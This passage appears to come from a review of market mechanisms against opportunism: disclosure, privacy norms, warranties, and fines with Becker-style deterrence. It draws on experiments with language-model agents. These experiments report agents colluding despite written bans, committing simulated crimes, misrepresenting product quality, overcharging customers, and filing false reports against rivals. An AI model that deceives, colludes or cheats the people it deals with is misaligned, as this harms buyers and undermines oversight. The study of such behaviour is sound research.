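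As the market watches one group and finds nothing, that group's index tends to fall, while the indices of groups that had looked safe gradually rise again until the market watches them. This rotation should also include exchanges that the market has exempted because both sides had the same inspection report, since the inspector may become careless or start taking bribes from sellers.

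## Preventing opportunism by disclosure

A market that has found a crack in a cup can tell the buyer before the sale. The 2018 mechanism of Luo and colleagues is based on this idea. Opportunism requires the seller to know something that the buyer doesn't, so the sale is no longer opportunistic once the buyer knows it too. Sanctions, the main alternative, leave the buyer ignorant but make the sale a bad choice for the seller.

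### Revealing a fact

A revealing update, written reveal(ξ)ⱼ, is an operation by which the system tells agent *j* whether the fact ξ is true. It changes only the set of states that *j* cannot rule out:

*K*′(*j*, *s*) = the states in *K*(*j*, *s*) where ξ has the same truth value as in *s*

Before the update, the buyer cannot tell whether the cup is cracked or sound. When the system reveals that the cup is cracked, it removes the sound-cup state from the states the buyer considers possible. In the remaining state, the sale benefits the seller and leaves the buyer with a leaking cup, so the buyer now knows about the loss. If the cup had been sound, the same update would have removed the cracked-cup state instead.

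The update does not change what the seller knows about the cup, so the seller has the same rational alternatives as before. Luo and colleagues also argue that the update never gives the seller new ways to be opportunistic towards the buyer. But it can give the buyer new ways to be opportunistic towards the seller, for example if the market tells only the buyer that a dirty cup is a valuable antique. Telling both sides would prevent this.

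According to Luo and colleagues, an update eliminates opportunism if no knowledge asymmetry remains afterwards. An update can meet this definition even if the buyer stays ignorant, because knowledge asymmetry requires the seller to know that the buyer is ignorant, and it disappears if the seller merely becomes unsure. Suppose the market shows the buyer a photograph that is too blurry to reveal the crack, and the seller doesn't know how clear it is. The buyer still doesn't know about the crack, but the update counts as a success. Their theorems use a stricter condition that excludes this case by requiring that the buyer can infer the harm from the revealed fact.

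### When the buyer cannot refuse

After the update, as Luo and colleagues point out, the buyer may refuse the cracked cup or may have no other choice but to buy it. They say that the sale is not opportunistic in the second case, because the buyer knows about the crack. But this buyer still pays full price for a leaking cup and is no better off than an ignorant one, so the mechanism has changed only whether the sale counts as opportunistic. An armed robbery isn't opportunistic by this definition either, since the victim knows what is happening.

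Disclosure is a solution for a buyer who can walk away. The buyer can then refuse a cracked cup or offer what it is worth, and at that price both sides may gain. The model leaves out this choice because it treats selling and buying as a single action by the seller. If the buyer really has no alternative, the remaining problem is the seller's bargaining power, and a competing seller would help more than further disclosure.

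Disclosure can still help captive customers if it puts pressure on sellers. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a research review, describes a study of water suppliers in Massachusetts. A 1996 change in the law required larger suppliers to mail customers reports on contaminants in their water. These suppliers reduced their total violations by 30 to 44% and their more severe health violations by 40 to 57%. Households can rarely switch to another water supplier, so the improvement probably came from public pressure or embarrassment. The formal mechanism cannot represent this effect, because a revealing update changes only what the buyer knows.

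### Revealing the crack but not the wholesale price

If everyone had the same knowledge, there would be no opportunism, but Luo and colleagues consider equal knowledge unrealistic because agents may have legitimate secrets. They therefore add privacy norms, which are rules that agent *i* may keep a fact γ from agent *j*, such as the price that a seller originally paid for a cup. Formally, a privacy norm is Knowasym(*i*, *j*, γ), the same kind of asymmetry that makes opportunism possible. The market has to inform the buyer of the harm without revealing the price the seller paid.

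Let "harm" stand for the statement that the sale promotes the seller's value and demotes the buyer's. Revealing a true fact ξ both prevents opportunism and keeps the secret if

Know(*j*, ξ → harm, *s*) ∧ ¬Know(*j*, ξ → γ, *s*)

The buyer can infer the harm from the revealed fact but cannot infer the secret. If ξ is false, the same condition applies to ¬ξ.

Suppose the seller paid $2 for a cracked cup. The buyer knows only that sellers pay either $2 or $5 for such cups, and that cups at both prices are sometimes cracked. When the market reveals the crack, the buyer still considers both prices possible. The sale harms the buyer in either case, so the buyer learns about the harm but not the wholesale price.

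Now suppose the buyer knows that all cracked cups come from one batch, which cost sellers $2 per cup. Revealing the crack then leaves only one possible state, and the buyer learns the price. Luo and colleagues conclude that in a case like this no revealing update can both eliminate opportunism and respect the privacy norm, and that the system has to drop the norm. This does not follow, because a less specific fact might still work. Suppose cups can also leak because of a faulty glaze, which occurs in both batches. Before the market reveals anything, the buyer considers these states possible:

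| | Wholesale price $2 | Wholesale price $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked | yes | no |
| Faulty glaze | yes | yes |
| Sound | yes | yes |

If the market reveals only that the cup leaks, the buyer can rule out the bottom row but can't rule out either price. The buyer then knows enough to avoid the cup, and the seller keeps the secret.

A designer needs to consider only the least specific fact that would work, which is the harm itself. The market could announce that the sale would benefit the seller and leave the buyer worse off. If the buyer could infer the wholesale price from that, they could also infer it from any other fact that reveals the harm. So a suitable disclosure exists exactly when the buyer cannot infer the secret from the harm, at least where the harm concerns cups and money and not what the buyer knows. If faulty glazes also occurred only in the $2 batch, no disclosure would work.

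The formula can also require the market to reveal too much, because the buyer must know about the seller's gain as well as the buyer's own loss. If the seller values making a profit on the cup, the market has to reveal that the wholesale price was below the selling price, even though buyers don't need to know this to avoid a leaking cup.

Even when a disclosure meets the condition, it may reveal a lot about the secret, because the privacy norm protects only against certainty. Suppose each batch contains 50 cups, of which 18 leak in the $2 batch and 2 leak in the $5 batch. A buyer who knows these numbers, and that the cup is equally likely to be any of the 100, thinks there is a 50% chance that it cost $2. After learning that it leaks, the buyer raises this to 90%. The disclosure complies with the norm, but the seller might not feel that the secret was safe.

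The choice of words can also reveal the secret. If the market normally reports cracks as cracks and uses the vaguer word "leaks" only to protect a wholesale price, buyers may work out what "leaks" means. The market should therefore use the same word for every leaking cup.

### How hidden quality can destroy a market

Economists have studied the same problem since *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that hidden quality can stop trade altogether. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. In Akerlof's example, the quality *x* of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

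Since buyers cannot see quality, all cars sell at the same price *p*. Owners offer only the cars that they value at *p* or less, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. The average car on offer is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to a buyer, who will not pay *p* for it. This is true at any price up to 2. Above 2, every car is on offer, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so nobody trades at those prices either. If neither side could see quality, the average car would be worth 1 to an owner and 1.5 to a buyer, and they could agree on a price in between. The market therefore loses an average of half a unit of value per car because only owners can see quality, provided that buyers have enough money to buy all the cars.

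The number of opportunistic sales can be a misleading measure of how well a market works. Akerlof's market has no such sales, because nobody buys a car. Akerlof includes the loss of honest trade in the cost of dishonesty. By this measure, disclosure also benefits honest sellers and the buyers who had stayed away.

Asking a higher price does little to show that an item is good unless the buyer can check the seller's claim. In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026), sellers can communicate quality only through price. A seller who cares a lot about quality but has a poor item then has an incentive to ask the same price as a seller who cares less about quality but has a good item.

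*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the lemons model to AI products. If λ is the share of lemons, and good and bad products are worth *u*_H and *u*_L to a buyer who cannot tell them apart, the buyer will pay at most

(1 − λ)*u*_H + λ*u*_L

For example, suppose good products are worth $10 and cost $7 to make, while bad ones are worth $2. If a quarter of the products are bad, buyers who can't tell them apart will pay up to $8. If half are bad, buyers will pay only $6, so the makers of good products leave and the share of bad products rises further. Under full disclosure, competition drives the price of bad products down to what they cost to make. Similarly, a market that discloses cracks may still sell cracked cups, but at a low price and to people who want to use them as plant pots.

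### Why sellers stay silent

In theory, sellers might disclose quality without any intervention. Dranove and Jin describe an argument for this, known to economists as unraveling, that Grossman and Milgrom published separately in 1981. Suppose cups are worth $10, $8, $6 or $4, in equal numbers, and buyers will pay the average of $7 for a cup of unknown quality. If proof is free, the sellers of $10 cups will prove their quality. The average of the rest then falls to $6, so the sellers of $8 cups do the same. That lowers the average to $5, so the sellers of $6 cups follow. Only the sellers of $4 cups stay silent, and buyers can infer that any cup without proof is worth $4.

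Unraveling could also defeat a privacy norm. Sellers who had paid a lot for their stock might show their receipts to prove that they weren't overcharging, and buyers would then assume that sellers who showed no receipts had paid less. The norm lets each seller keep its costs secret, but it doesn't stop competitors from revealing theirs.

However, Dranove and Jin point out that unraveling depends on strong assumptions, for example that quality has a single dimension, that disclosure is free, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. They cite Mathios's study of salad dressings in the United States. Before nutrition labels became mandatory, many producers of higher-fat dressings did not disclose the fat content. The fattest of these dressings lost significant sales once they had to carry labels, which suggests that buyers had not already assumed the worst.

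*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a similar problem in an experiment where one player could disclose or withhold private information from another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. This suggests that a seller can profit from not mentioning that a cup is cracked, especially when buyers rarely buy cups.

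Compulsory disclosure may give sellers a reason to avoid learning about defects. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish all the results. Similarly, a seller who must report every known crack may stop looking at the bottoms of the cups. The sales would no longer count as opportunistic, but buyers would receive just as many leaking cups. The market can avoid this by requiring an inspection instead of a report of what the seller knows.

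### Who checks the facts?

A system can make a revealing update only if it knows whether the fact is true. If the market cannot inspect a cup, it can only pass on what the seller says, and a dishonest seller will deny the crack. For this reason, markets often rely on outside inspectors, but inspectors have incentives of their own. Dranove and Jin note that companies issuing bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Inspectors who test car emissions can attract business by passing cars that should fail, so many local authorities test the inspectors anonymously.

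Bad certification can be worse than none, because a buyer who relies on a worthless certificate may take less care than one who has no information. According to the same review, Edelman found that websites certified by TRUSTe, an organisation that vouched for trustworthiness online, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Edelman attributed this to TRUSTe issuing certificates without much checking. Buyers in the formal model do not face this risk, because whatever the system reveals is true.

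A marketplace may also have a reason to withhold information. In *Persuasion in Lemons Markets*, Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras (2025) ask what a designer should publicly reveal about quality when sellers know more than buyers. To maximise the number of trades, the designer should group efficient sellers with inefficient ones, so that buyers cannot fully distinguish them. If the designer instead gives enough weight to the total gains from trade, the best signal fully identifies low-quality goods but groups middling goods with the best. A marketplace that earns a commission on every sale may prefer the signal that maximises the number of trades.

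### Which facts, and will the buyer understand them?

When the system does not know what a buyer cares about, Luo and colleagues suggest revealing whatever might matter under any of the buyer's possible value systems. For example, a 3D scan of the cup could help both a buyer who wants to drink from it and one who cares about its appearance. They admit that this becomes difficult when there are many possible value systems. A scan would not reveal lead in the glaze, and each additional disclosure is more likely to conflict with a privacy norm.

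Revealing only some aspects of quality can make the others worse. Dranove and Jin describe Lu's study of American nursing homes after the government began publishing some measures of their quality. The published measures did not improve significantly, while the unpublished ones got worse. A ceramics market that reported only cracks might likewise encourage sellers to skimp on glaze.

The buyer must also draw the right inference. Luo's agents do this automatically, but people often don't use the information they receive. In research that Dranove and Jin summarise, published ratings led only 0.7% of retired US federal employees to change their health plan. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person who changed, but only $1.11 when averaged over everybody. Some of the others may already have had the right plan, although the researchers also found enormous inertia. In another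 study, General Motors employees responded to overall ratings of health plans but not to specific measures. This is another reason to make disclosures less specific. Most people will find "this cup leaks" more useful than a technical report on the glaze, and it also reveals less about where the cup came from.

Language-model agents may not use disclosures well either. Many buyers in Coffey and colleagues' simulated car sales overpaid despite a monitor's warnings. A specific disclosure, such as a statement that the transmission is failing, might have worked better because it is more informative than a warning of deception. Still, a designer should test whether buyers act on a disclosure before relying on it to protect them.

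### Warranties instead of information

A warranty protects the buyer even if the seller does not disclose the defect in advance. Akerlof lists guarantees among the institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, because they shift the risk from the buyer to the seller. A seller who knows a cup is cracked expects to pay for a refund or replacement, so they have less to gain from hiding the crack. In Luo's terms, the warranty leaves the knowledge asymmetry in place but compensates the buyer for the loss. It also protects the wholesale price, since the seller does not have to reveal anything about the batch.

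However, warranties work only for some products. Dranove and Jin observe that they are common for cars and televisions but not for light bulbs, which are worth too little to justify the trouble of making a claim. Warranties also tend to cover complete failure rather than smaller differences in quality. They are rare for services such as hospital care, which patients find hard to judge even afterwards. A warranty on a cheap cup is useful only if returning it is very easy, and the buyer and seller may still disagree about whether the cup was cracked when it arrived.

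### Disclosure between software agents

Some experiments with language-model agents have tested the effect of revealing private values and costs, which a privacy norm might protect. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), all agents in a simulated auction received rough rankings of the traders' values and costs, and some also received the exact figures. With all four models tested, giving the exact figures only to buyers reduced the sellers' share of the gains, and giving them only to sellers increased it. This suggests that sellers have good reason to keep their wholesale prices private.

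Miceli-Barone and colleagues, however, found that the better-informed side got less when agents bargained by exchanging messages. The findings may disagree because the trading formats differed, so whether revealing a wholesale price hurts the seller may depend on how the agents trade. The auction experiment also used only 15 markets per condition.

Giving both sides the exact figures also had mixed effects in the auction, reducing the total gains for the GPT models and Grok but improving the result for Gemini. Equal knowledge therefore does not guarantee that agents will trade well. Neither experiment involved a hidden defect, so neither shows whether disclosing one would protect a buyer.

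For defects, cryptography can verify a fact while revealing little else. Suppose an inspector digitally signs a report that gives a cup's condition, batch and wholesale price. The seller's agent could use a zero-knowledge proof to show the buyer's agent that the signed report lists the cup as not leaking, without revealing the rest of the report. The buyer's agent would not have to trust the seller. Its owner could also instruct it to assume the worst whenever a seller failed to provide such a proof, which it would do more consistently than the people who bought unlabelled salad dressing did.

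The proof hides the rest of the report, but the buyer can still combine the proven fact with other knowledge. If the buyer knows that all leaking cups come from the $2 batch, proving that a cup leaks also reveals its wholesale price, however good the cryptography is. The proof also establishes only what the inspector signed. The inspector may have missed the crack, or the seller may ship a different cup.

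## Preventing opportunism by rules and sanctions

A market sometimes cannot inform the buyer about a crack in an item for sale, because it detects the crack too late or because disclosure would reveal a secret protected by a privacy norm. It can instead change what the seller is able or willing to do. Regimentation builds a rule into the system so that nobody can break it. An enforcement norm leaves agents free to break the rule but sanctions them if they do.

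### Blocking an action or punishing it

Escrow is an example of regimentation. The marketplace holds the buyer's payment until a courier scans the parcel at the buyer's door, so a seller who ships nothing never gets the money. A $50 fine for any seller whose cup arrives cracked is an enforcement norm. The seller can still ship a cracked cup, but the fine is meant to deter this.

Regimentation works whatever the seller's motives, and nobody has to catch or punish anyone. But the market must be able to recognise the forbidden action before it takes effect. A delivery scan is easy to check, but a seller can also get one by shipping an empty box. To block every sale of a cracked cup, the market would have to inspect every cup.

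Regimentation also leaves no room for justified exceptions. If the marketplace's software deleted phone numbers from all messages to stop sellers from contacting buyers outside the platform, the seller in the earlier example could not phone the buyer about the dangerously sharp edge. Under an enforcement norm, the seller could make the call and then contest the fine.

### A sanction attached to a state

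Luo's second remedy, after disclosure, uses enforcement norms. In the thesis, such a norm is a pair (φ, *S*), where φ describes a forbidden state and *S* is a set of sanctions. Whenever the system reaches a state where φ holds, the sanctions in *S* become true there as well. The norm for the cup is

(the seller has the money ∧ the buyer has a broken cup, {fine})

The norm changes how good the outcomes are, but not which actions the seller can perform or what the seller knows about the cup. According to Luo, the norm eliminates an opportunistic action if the action is no longer one of the agent's rational alternatives, meaning that another available action now dominates it.

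This form of norm applies however the forbidden state came about. A careless packer pays the same fine as a cheat, and so does a seller whose customer drops a cup that arrived intact. Luo chose the form for its simplicity. Under the norms in the monitoring framework, which can forbid a specific action, the seller in the last case would at least avoid the fine.

A more serious problem is that the formal update, taken literally, fines honest sellers too. It adds the sanction to every state where φ holds and to every state that some agent cannot tell apart from one of those. Luo does this so that all the agents know about the sanction. But after a sale, the buyer cannot tell a sound cup from a cracked one, so the rule fines the seller for either and gives nobody a reason to prefer selling sound cups. This doesn't show up in the thesis because its worked example leaves out the sound cup. Attaching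 the sanction only to states where φ holds would solve the problem. The fine would still deter a seller who knows about the crack, because she would foresee it.

### When the market does not know what the seller wants

A designer who doesn't know the agents' values needs one sanction that works for all the values they might have. Let *V* be the set of possible pairs of value systems, one for the seller and one for the buyer. The norm succeeds if, for every pair in *V*, it removes the opportunistic action from the seller's rational alternatives.

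In Luo's example, the seller can sell a cracked cup at the normal price or keep it. The buyer cares most about not having a broken cup. Selling the cup would ruin the seller's reputation, and the seller may rank either money or reputation higher. The first two rows below follow the thesis, and the third shows what happens if the fine doesn't meet the thesis's condition.

| | Seller who ranks money first | Seller who ranks reputation first |
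|---|---|---|
| No fine | sells (opportunistic) | keeps the cup |
| Avoiding the fine ranks above money | keeps the cup | keeps the cup |
| Avoiding the fine ranks below money | sells | keeps the cup |

One fine is enough here, because sellers who care about reputation don't need to be deterred. The designer only has to make sure that every seller who puts money first would give up the money from cheating to avoid the fine.

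Luo also gives a harder case in an abstract table, where each of two actions is opportunistic under one pair of value systems. For example, suppose a seller has a cracked cup with a beautiful pattern and an intact cup with a faded pattern, and a buyer has ordered a cup after seeing a photograph of a perfect one.

| | Send the cracked cup | Send the faded cup |
|---|---|---|
| Seller wants to clear cracked stock, buyer wants to drink from the cup | opportunistic, and the seller's choice | harmless |
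| Seller wants to clear faded stock, buyer wants an ornament | harmless | opportunistic, and the seller's choice |

The norm has to make each seller switch to the other cup. A fine for sending cracked cups corrects the seller in the top row but not the one in the bottom row, and a fine for sending faded cups does the reverse. A single sanction on one outcome would work only if one seller wanted to avoid it and the other wanted to receive it. This is conceivable because Luo allows sanctions to be rewards, but a market cannot count on it.

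Luo states this problem but gives no general solution. In practice, the market can replace the unknown value with a known fact by asking buyers what they want the cup for. It can then fine sellers who send one that is unfit for that purpose.

Luo compares this task to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested agents produce good outcomes. The rules work if, whatever the agents' preferences, every outcome that the theory predicts is one that the designer wants. In Luo's version, the predicted outcomes are the seller's rational alternatives and the unwanted outcomes are opportunistic actions, so a remedy works if none of the seller's rational alternatives is ever opportunistic. Disclosure to the buyer changes only which actions are opportunistic, while a norm can also change the seller's rational alternatives.

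Luo admits ignoring the new opportunism that a sanction might create. For example, a seller who would have sent the cracked cup to somebody who wanted an ornament might send the faded one instead to avoid the fine. Luo's criterion also doesn't take the value of trade into account, so a fine on every sale would satisfy it by closing the market. Economists usually also require that people gain something by taking part.

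### How large the fine must be

With ranked values, the size of a fine makes no difference, because "I have not paid a fine" is either true or false. A seller who ranks this value above getting the full price will give up the sale to avoid a $1 fine, and one who ranks it lower will sell the cup even if the fine is $1,000. Adding thresholds such as "I have at least $500" would make the size matter, but only when the fine left the seller below a threshold.

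The model also assumes that a sanction follows every violation. If the market instead inspects only some cups, and the seller can't tell which, the sale may bring the money without the fine. A seller who puts money first prefers that outcome to keeping the cup. Keeping the cup therefore no longer dominates selling it, and selling remains a rational alternative even if the seller has only one chance in a thousand of escaping the fine. Under a strict reading, Luo's mechanism cannot deter this seller in any market that sometimes misses a violation.

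The economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime avoids both problems by comparing the gain with the expected penalty. If cheating brings a gain *G*, the market detects it with probability *p* and the fine is *F*, then cheating doesn't pay when

*pF* > *G*, or *F* > *G*/*p*

If cheating gains $20 and has a 25% chance of being detected, the fine must exceed $80 to make cheating unprofitable on average. A fine of $70 would cost the cheat an average of $17.50, leaving a profit of $2.50. If the market also takes back the $20 from cheats it catches, the fine only has to exceed $60.

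In this formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine. People don't behave quite like this. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites research that found that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. A large fine also works only if the market can collect it. A seller who can leave and return under a new name risks only the money the market already holds.

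### Why false alarms weaken deterrence

Becker's condition as stated above assumes that honest sellers never pay the fine. Suppose the market fines cheats with probability *h* and honest sellers with probability *f*. Honesty then costs *fF* on average and cheating costs *hF*, so a seller compares the gain with the difference between them. Cheating doesn't pay when

*F* > *G*/(*h* − *f*)

The fine must exceed $25 to deter cheating if the gain is $20, the market catches 80% of cheats and there are no false alarms. It must exceed about $28.60 if the false alarm rate is 10%, and $100 if the rate is 60%.

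False alarms weaken deterrence because sellers can be fined even when they are honest. If the market fines honest and dishonest sellers equally often, no fine, however large, will deter cheating.

Raising the fine can restore deterrence as long as *h* is greater than *f*, but false alarms make honest sellers pay the fine too. At the minimum deterrent fine, an honest seller loses about $2.90 per sale when the false alarm rate is 10% and $60 when it is 60%. Honest sellers with small margins will leave. With the text classifier from the earlier comparison, which caught 81% of lies and flagged 47% of truthful speakers, the fine would have to be about $59, and honest sellers would lose nearly $28 per sale. Reducing false alarms is better than raising the fine because it both strengthens deterrence and helps honest sellers.

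### Rules that exist only in writing

Older multi-agent systems had monitors that could fine or exclude agents. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), norms for language-model agents depend more on verbal guidance beforehand than on punishment afterwards. To give this guidance, the operator only has to add a paragraph to the agent's instructions.

In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested how well prohibiting collusion works. Two simulated firms sold the same two goods and repeatedly chose how much of each to produce. They could raise their profits at the buyers' expense by dividing the market, with each dominating one good. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, alone and in mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each set of rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rules and in 44.4% of runs where the firms' instructions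 prohibited it. For GPT-5 Mini, average collusion was worse with the prohibition.

In the remaining 90 runs, a program checked for signs of market division and responded with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Severe collusion fell to 5.6%. The firms did not always obey, since the program issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in total.

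The improvement is impressively large, but sanctions may not explain all of it. The firms under enforcement also got a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to return to good standing, while the written ban never changed. A run with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. The program also penalised much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the measure would have missed firms that found another way to collude.

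Ye and Steinhardt also saw written rules fail with agents they had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulated markets. Despite explicit instructions to follow the rules, these agents broke them much more often than agents trained on good advice and secure code.

### Crime in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared regimentation and enforcement in a simulated town of ten agents running on a Grok model. The agents could work, vote and talk, but also punch, intimidate, steal and burn down buildings. They committed 191 crimes in five runs without enforcement, and more when there were sanctions for proven crimes (267 in one version and 260 in another). They committed none when the software refused every attempted crime.

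Sanctions could have little effect in those runs, because victims had to walk to a police station to report a crime and seldom did. The team then let victims report from anywhere and tested two versions. In the first, a report succeeded with a probability based on Australian police statistics, and 42% of reports led to a sanction. In the second, a signed record of every action served as proof, and 92% of reports led to a sanction. The agents committed 154 crimes in the first version and 118 in the second.

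One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of these crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not deter the agents that received them.

Their own figures suggest a simpler explanation, that the penalty was too small. Intimidating somebody earned 80 points of influence, and the penalty was 210. But victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points with certain proof and 34 without it, and an agent that understood the odds would have kept offending. By Becker's formula, the penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points in the first case and 500 in the second.

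Even a larger penalty might not have stopped Anchor, whose instructions were to create conflict and which treated being reported as more conflict. Anchor resembles Luo's seller who ranks money above avoiding the fine. If an agent values conflict more than influence, no loss of influence will deter it. The other agents, which had no such instructions, committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. The difference is consistent with deterrence, but their instructions also described the proof as certain, so the description alone may have had an effect.

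Regimentation had limits too. In one run, the software allowed a fixed number of each crime, and when the agents had used up their allowance of intimidation, they started punching. Another limit was that the software could refuse only specific types of action. It could not detect whether a permitted message was misleading, and a misleading message is often all an opportunistic seller needs.

### Mediators, contracts and courts

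Regimentation can also be voluntary. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents barter goods for 200 rounds. An agent could accept a trade, take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen gradually added 16 traders programmed to always do this, and tested eight sets of rules once each.

The honest traders' total score was highest, at 1,556, when they could hand a trade to a neutral mediator that carried out both sides of it. They scored 1,288 with an automatic regulator that issued fines and suspensions, 1,209 with conversation alone, 1,105 with public reputation scores, 852 with a court for complaints, and 685 with a rule that let traders give up 1 point to take 3 from somebody else.

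Ng and Shen attribute the last result to agents leaving the punishing to others. But if nobody had punished anyone, the market should have done about as well as the one with only conversation. Instead, it scored 189 in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had joined, while the conversation-only market scored 318. Perhaps the agents punished each other a lot, or single runs vary widely. In a later run with the mediator, the researchers replaced the programmed cheats with agents instructed to sabotage the market, and the honest traders' score rose by 14%. The mediator's lead over the court is probably real, but the ranking of the rules in the middle could easily change in another run.

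*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four simple games in which players can gain by cheating. All six cheated when the games had no additional rules. Mediators and contracts reduced cheating most, while repeated play reduced it much less when partners changed.

A contract here is a sanction that both sides agree to in advance. In one of the games, two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who cheats pays the other player 2. Against a partner who cooperates, cheating now earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. Against a partner who cheats, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while cheating earns 1 because the two payments cancel out. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

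Contracts worked less well in Ng and Shen's market, where agents had to propose, review and sign each one. With contracts, the agents completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk, and they broke 21% of the contracts that came due.

### Leaving punishment to the agents

Letting agents punish each other removes the need for a central authority, but they must punish the right ones. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents each received 20 tokens per round and could contribute to a common fund, which grew by 60% before everyone shared it equally. Agents could join a group in which members could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member.

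If all seven join, a member who contributes nothing gains 20 × (1 − 1.6/7), or about 15.4 tokens. If each of the other six spent one token on punishment, that member would lose 18. Six tokens would therefore have been enough to make contributing nothing unprofitable, but few of the models relied on punishment. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people did in the original experiment, and gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. The early reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how much current models would contribute, but they show that agents can cooperate without much punishment.

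Punishment can even reduce cooperation. In an experiment in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's final contributions to a common fund by about 12 tokens, but lowered those of language-model agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents that contributed more tended to receive more punishment. In the false alarm formula, this means *f* was greater than *h*, so harsher punishment would have strengthened the incentive not to contribute.

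The choice of model matters too. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents punished sparingly and did somewhat better as a result, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. The same review notes that experimenters usually tell the agents the payoffs, so the results don't show what the agents would care about in a real market.

### False reports and dishonest judges

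A seller who can report competitors can also be opportunistic by reporting them falsely. Ye and Steinhardt began with a rule that removed any agent as soon as another agent reported it. In two of their three simulated settings, the agents trained on bad data filed false reports against their rivals, although nobody had trained or instructed them to do so. In those settings, the rule removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones.

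Removing agents for filing false reports also hurt honest agents that had made a mistake. The most reliable solution was to give each agent a reputation as a reporter:

ρ = (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*))

Here *v* is the number of reports that a checker has confirmed, *n* is the number it has rejected, and *k* sets how heavily false reports count. Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. With *k* = 3, one confirmed report raises this to 3/4, but one false report lowers it to 1/3 and a second to 1/6. The system checks an accusation only when the accusers' reputations add up to at least 2/3, so agents that often file false reports soon have little influence. This rule came first or second among five in 11 of 12 comparisons.

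The authority that imposes the sanctions may also be dishonest. In another study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the town's agents among three organisations and let one of them run the platform. When that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, its own agents committed 71 crimes, and it upheld none of the 42 complaints about them but all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions.

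The researchers had scripted the cheating, and the shared record blocked it by design, so this last result illustrates the design more than it tests it. Two of them also designed the underlying protocol. Still, the danger is already known in commerce, where some marketplaces sell their own goods alongside those of the sellers they police.

### Sanctions where quality is hidden

The experiments closest to the cracked cup example give one side private information about quality. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for expert services, such as car repair, with GPT-5.1 playing four experts and four customers. Each customer has a big or a small problem, and only the expert knows which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both.

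In single-round markets, trade mostly broke down unless the experts had instructions to care about overall welfare or the rules made them liable. Liability in this experiment was a form of regimentation because experts could not leave a problem unsolved, although they could still overcharge. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) also reports no successful trade between AI agents in single-round markets without liability.

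When the market ran for 16 rounds, most customers took part, but the experts kept cheating them. When customers could recognise experts they had dealt with before, the effects on honesty were small and inconsistent.

One set of rules required experts to charge for the treatment they provided. In theory, this should have been enough to keep experts honest. An expert who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 either way, and so has no reason to choose the wrong one. An expert who charges 8 for the expensive treatment earns more by giving it to everybody. Customers could therefore have picked honest experts by comparing profit margins, but the GPT-5.1 customers mostly looked for low prices.

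In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online shop where GPT-4o sellers knew the true quality of their goods and chose what quality to advertise. The sellers misrepresented quality when customer ratings were the only check on them. Ratings are weakest against sellers who are about to leave. Lei and colleagues cite a finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before the sellers left the site.

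The team then let sellers back a claim with a deposit. A buyer who found the claim to be false could pay a small fee to challenge it and receive the deposit. This reduced deception. A seller's profit on an item was

price − production cost − deposit, if the seller lost a challenge

The deposit corresponds to Becker's fine, and the share of buyers who challenge a false claim corresponds to the chance of detection. If a seller saves $20 by supplying a bad cup as a good one and a quarter of buyers would challenge it, the deposit must exceed $80. But a deposit that large gives nearly every buyer a reason to complain, and if all of them did, any deposit over $20 would be enough. The market also holds the money in advance, so a dishonest seller cannot escape the fine by disappearing.

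In the simulation, a challenge succeeded only if the claim was false. With real cups, a buyer could crack an undamaged cup at home and claim the deposit, which would be opportunism by the buyer.

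## Monitoring against privacy and autonomy

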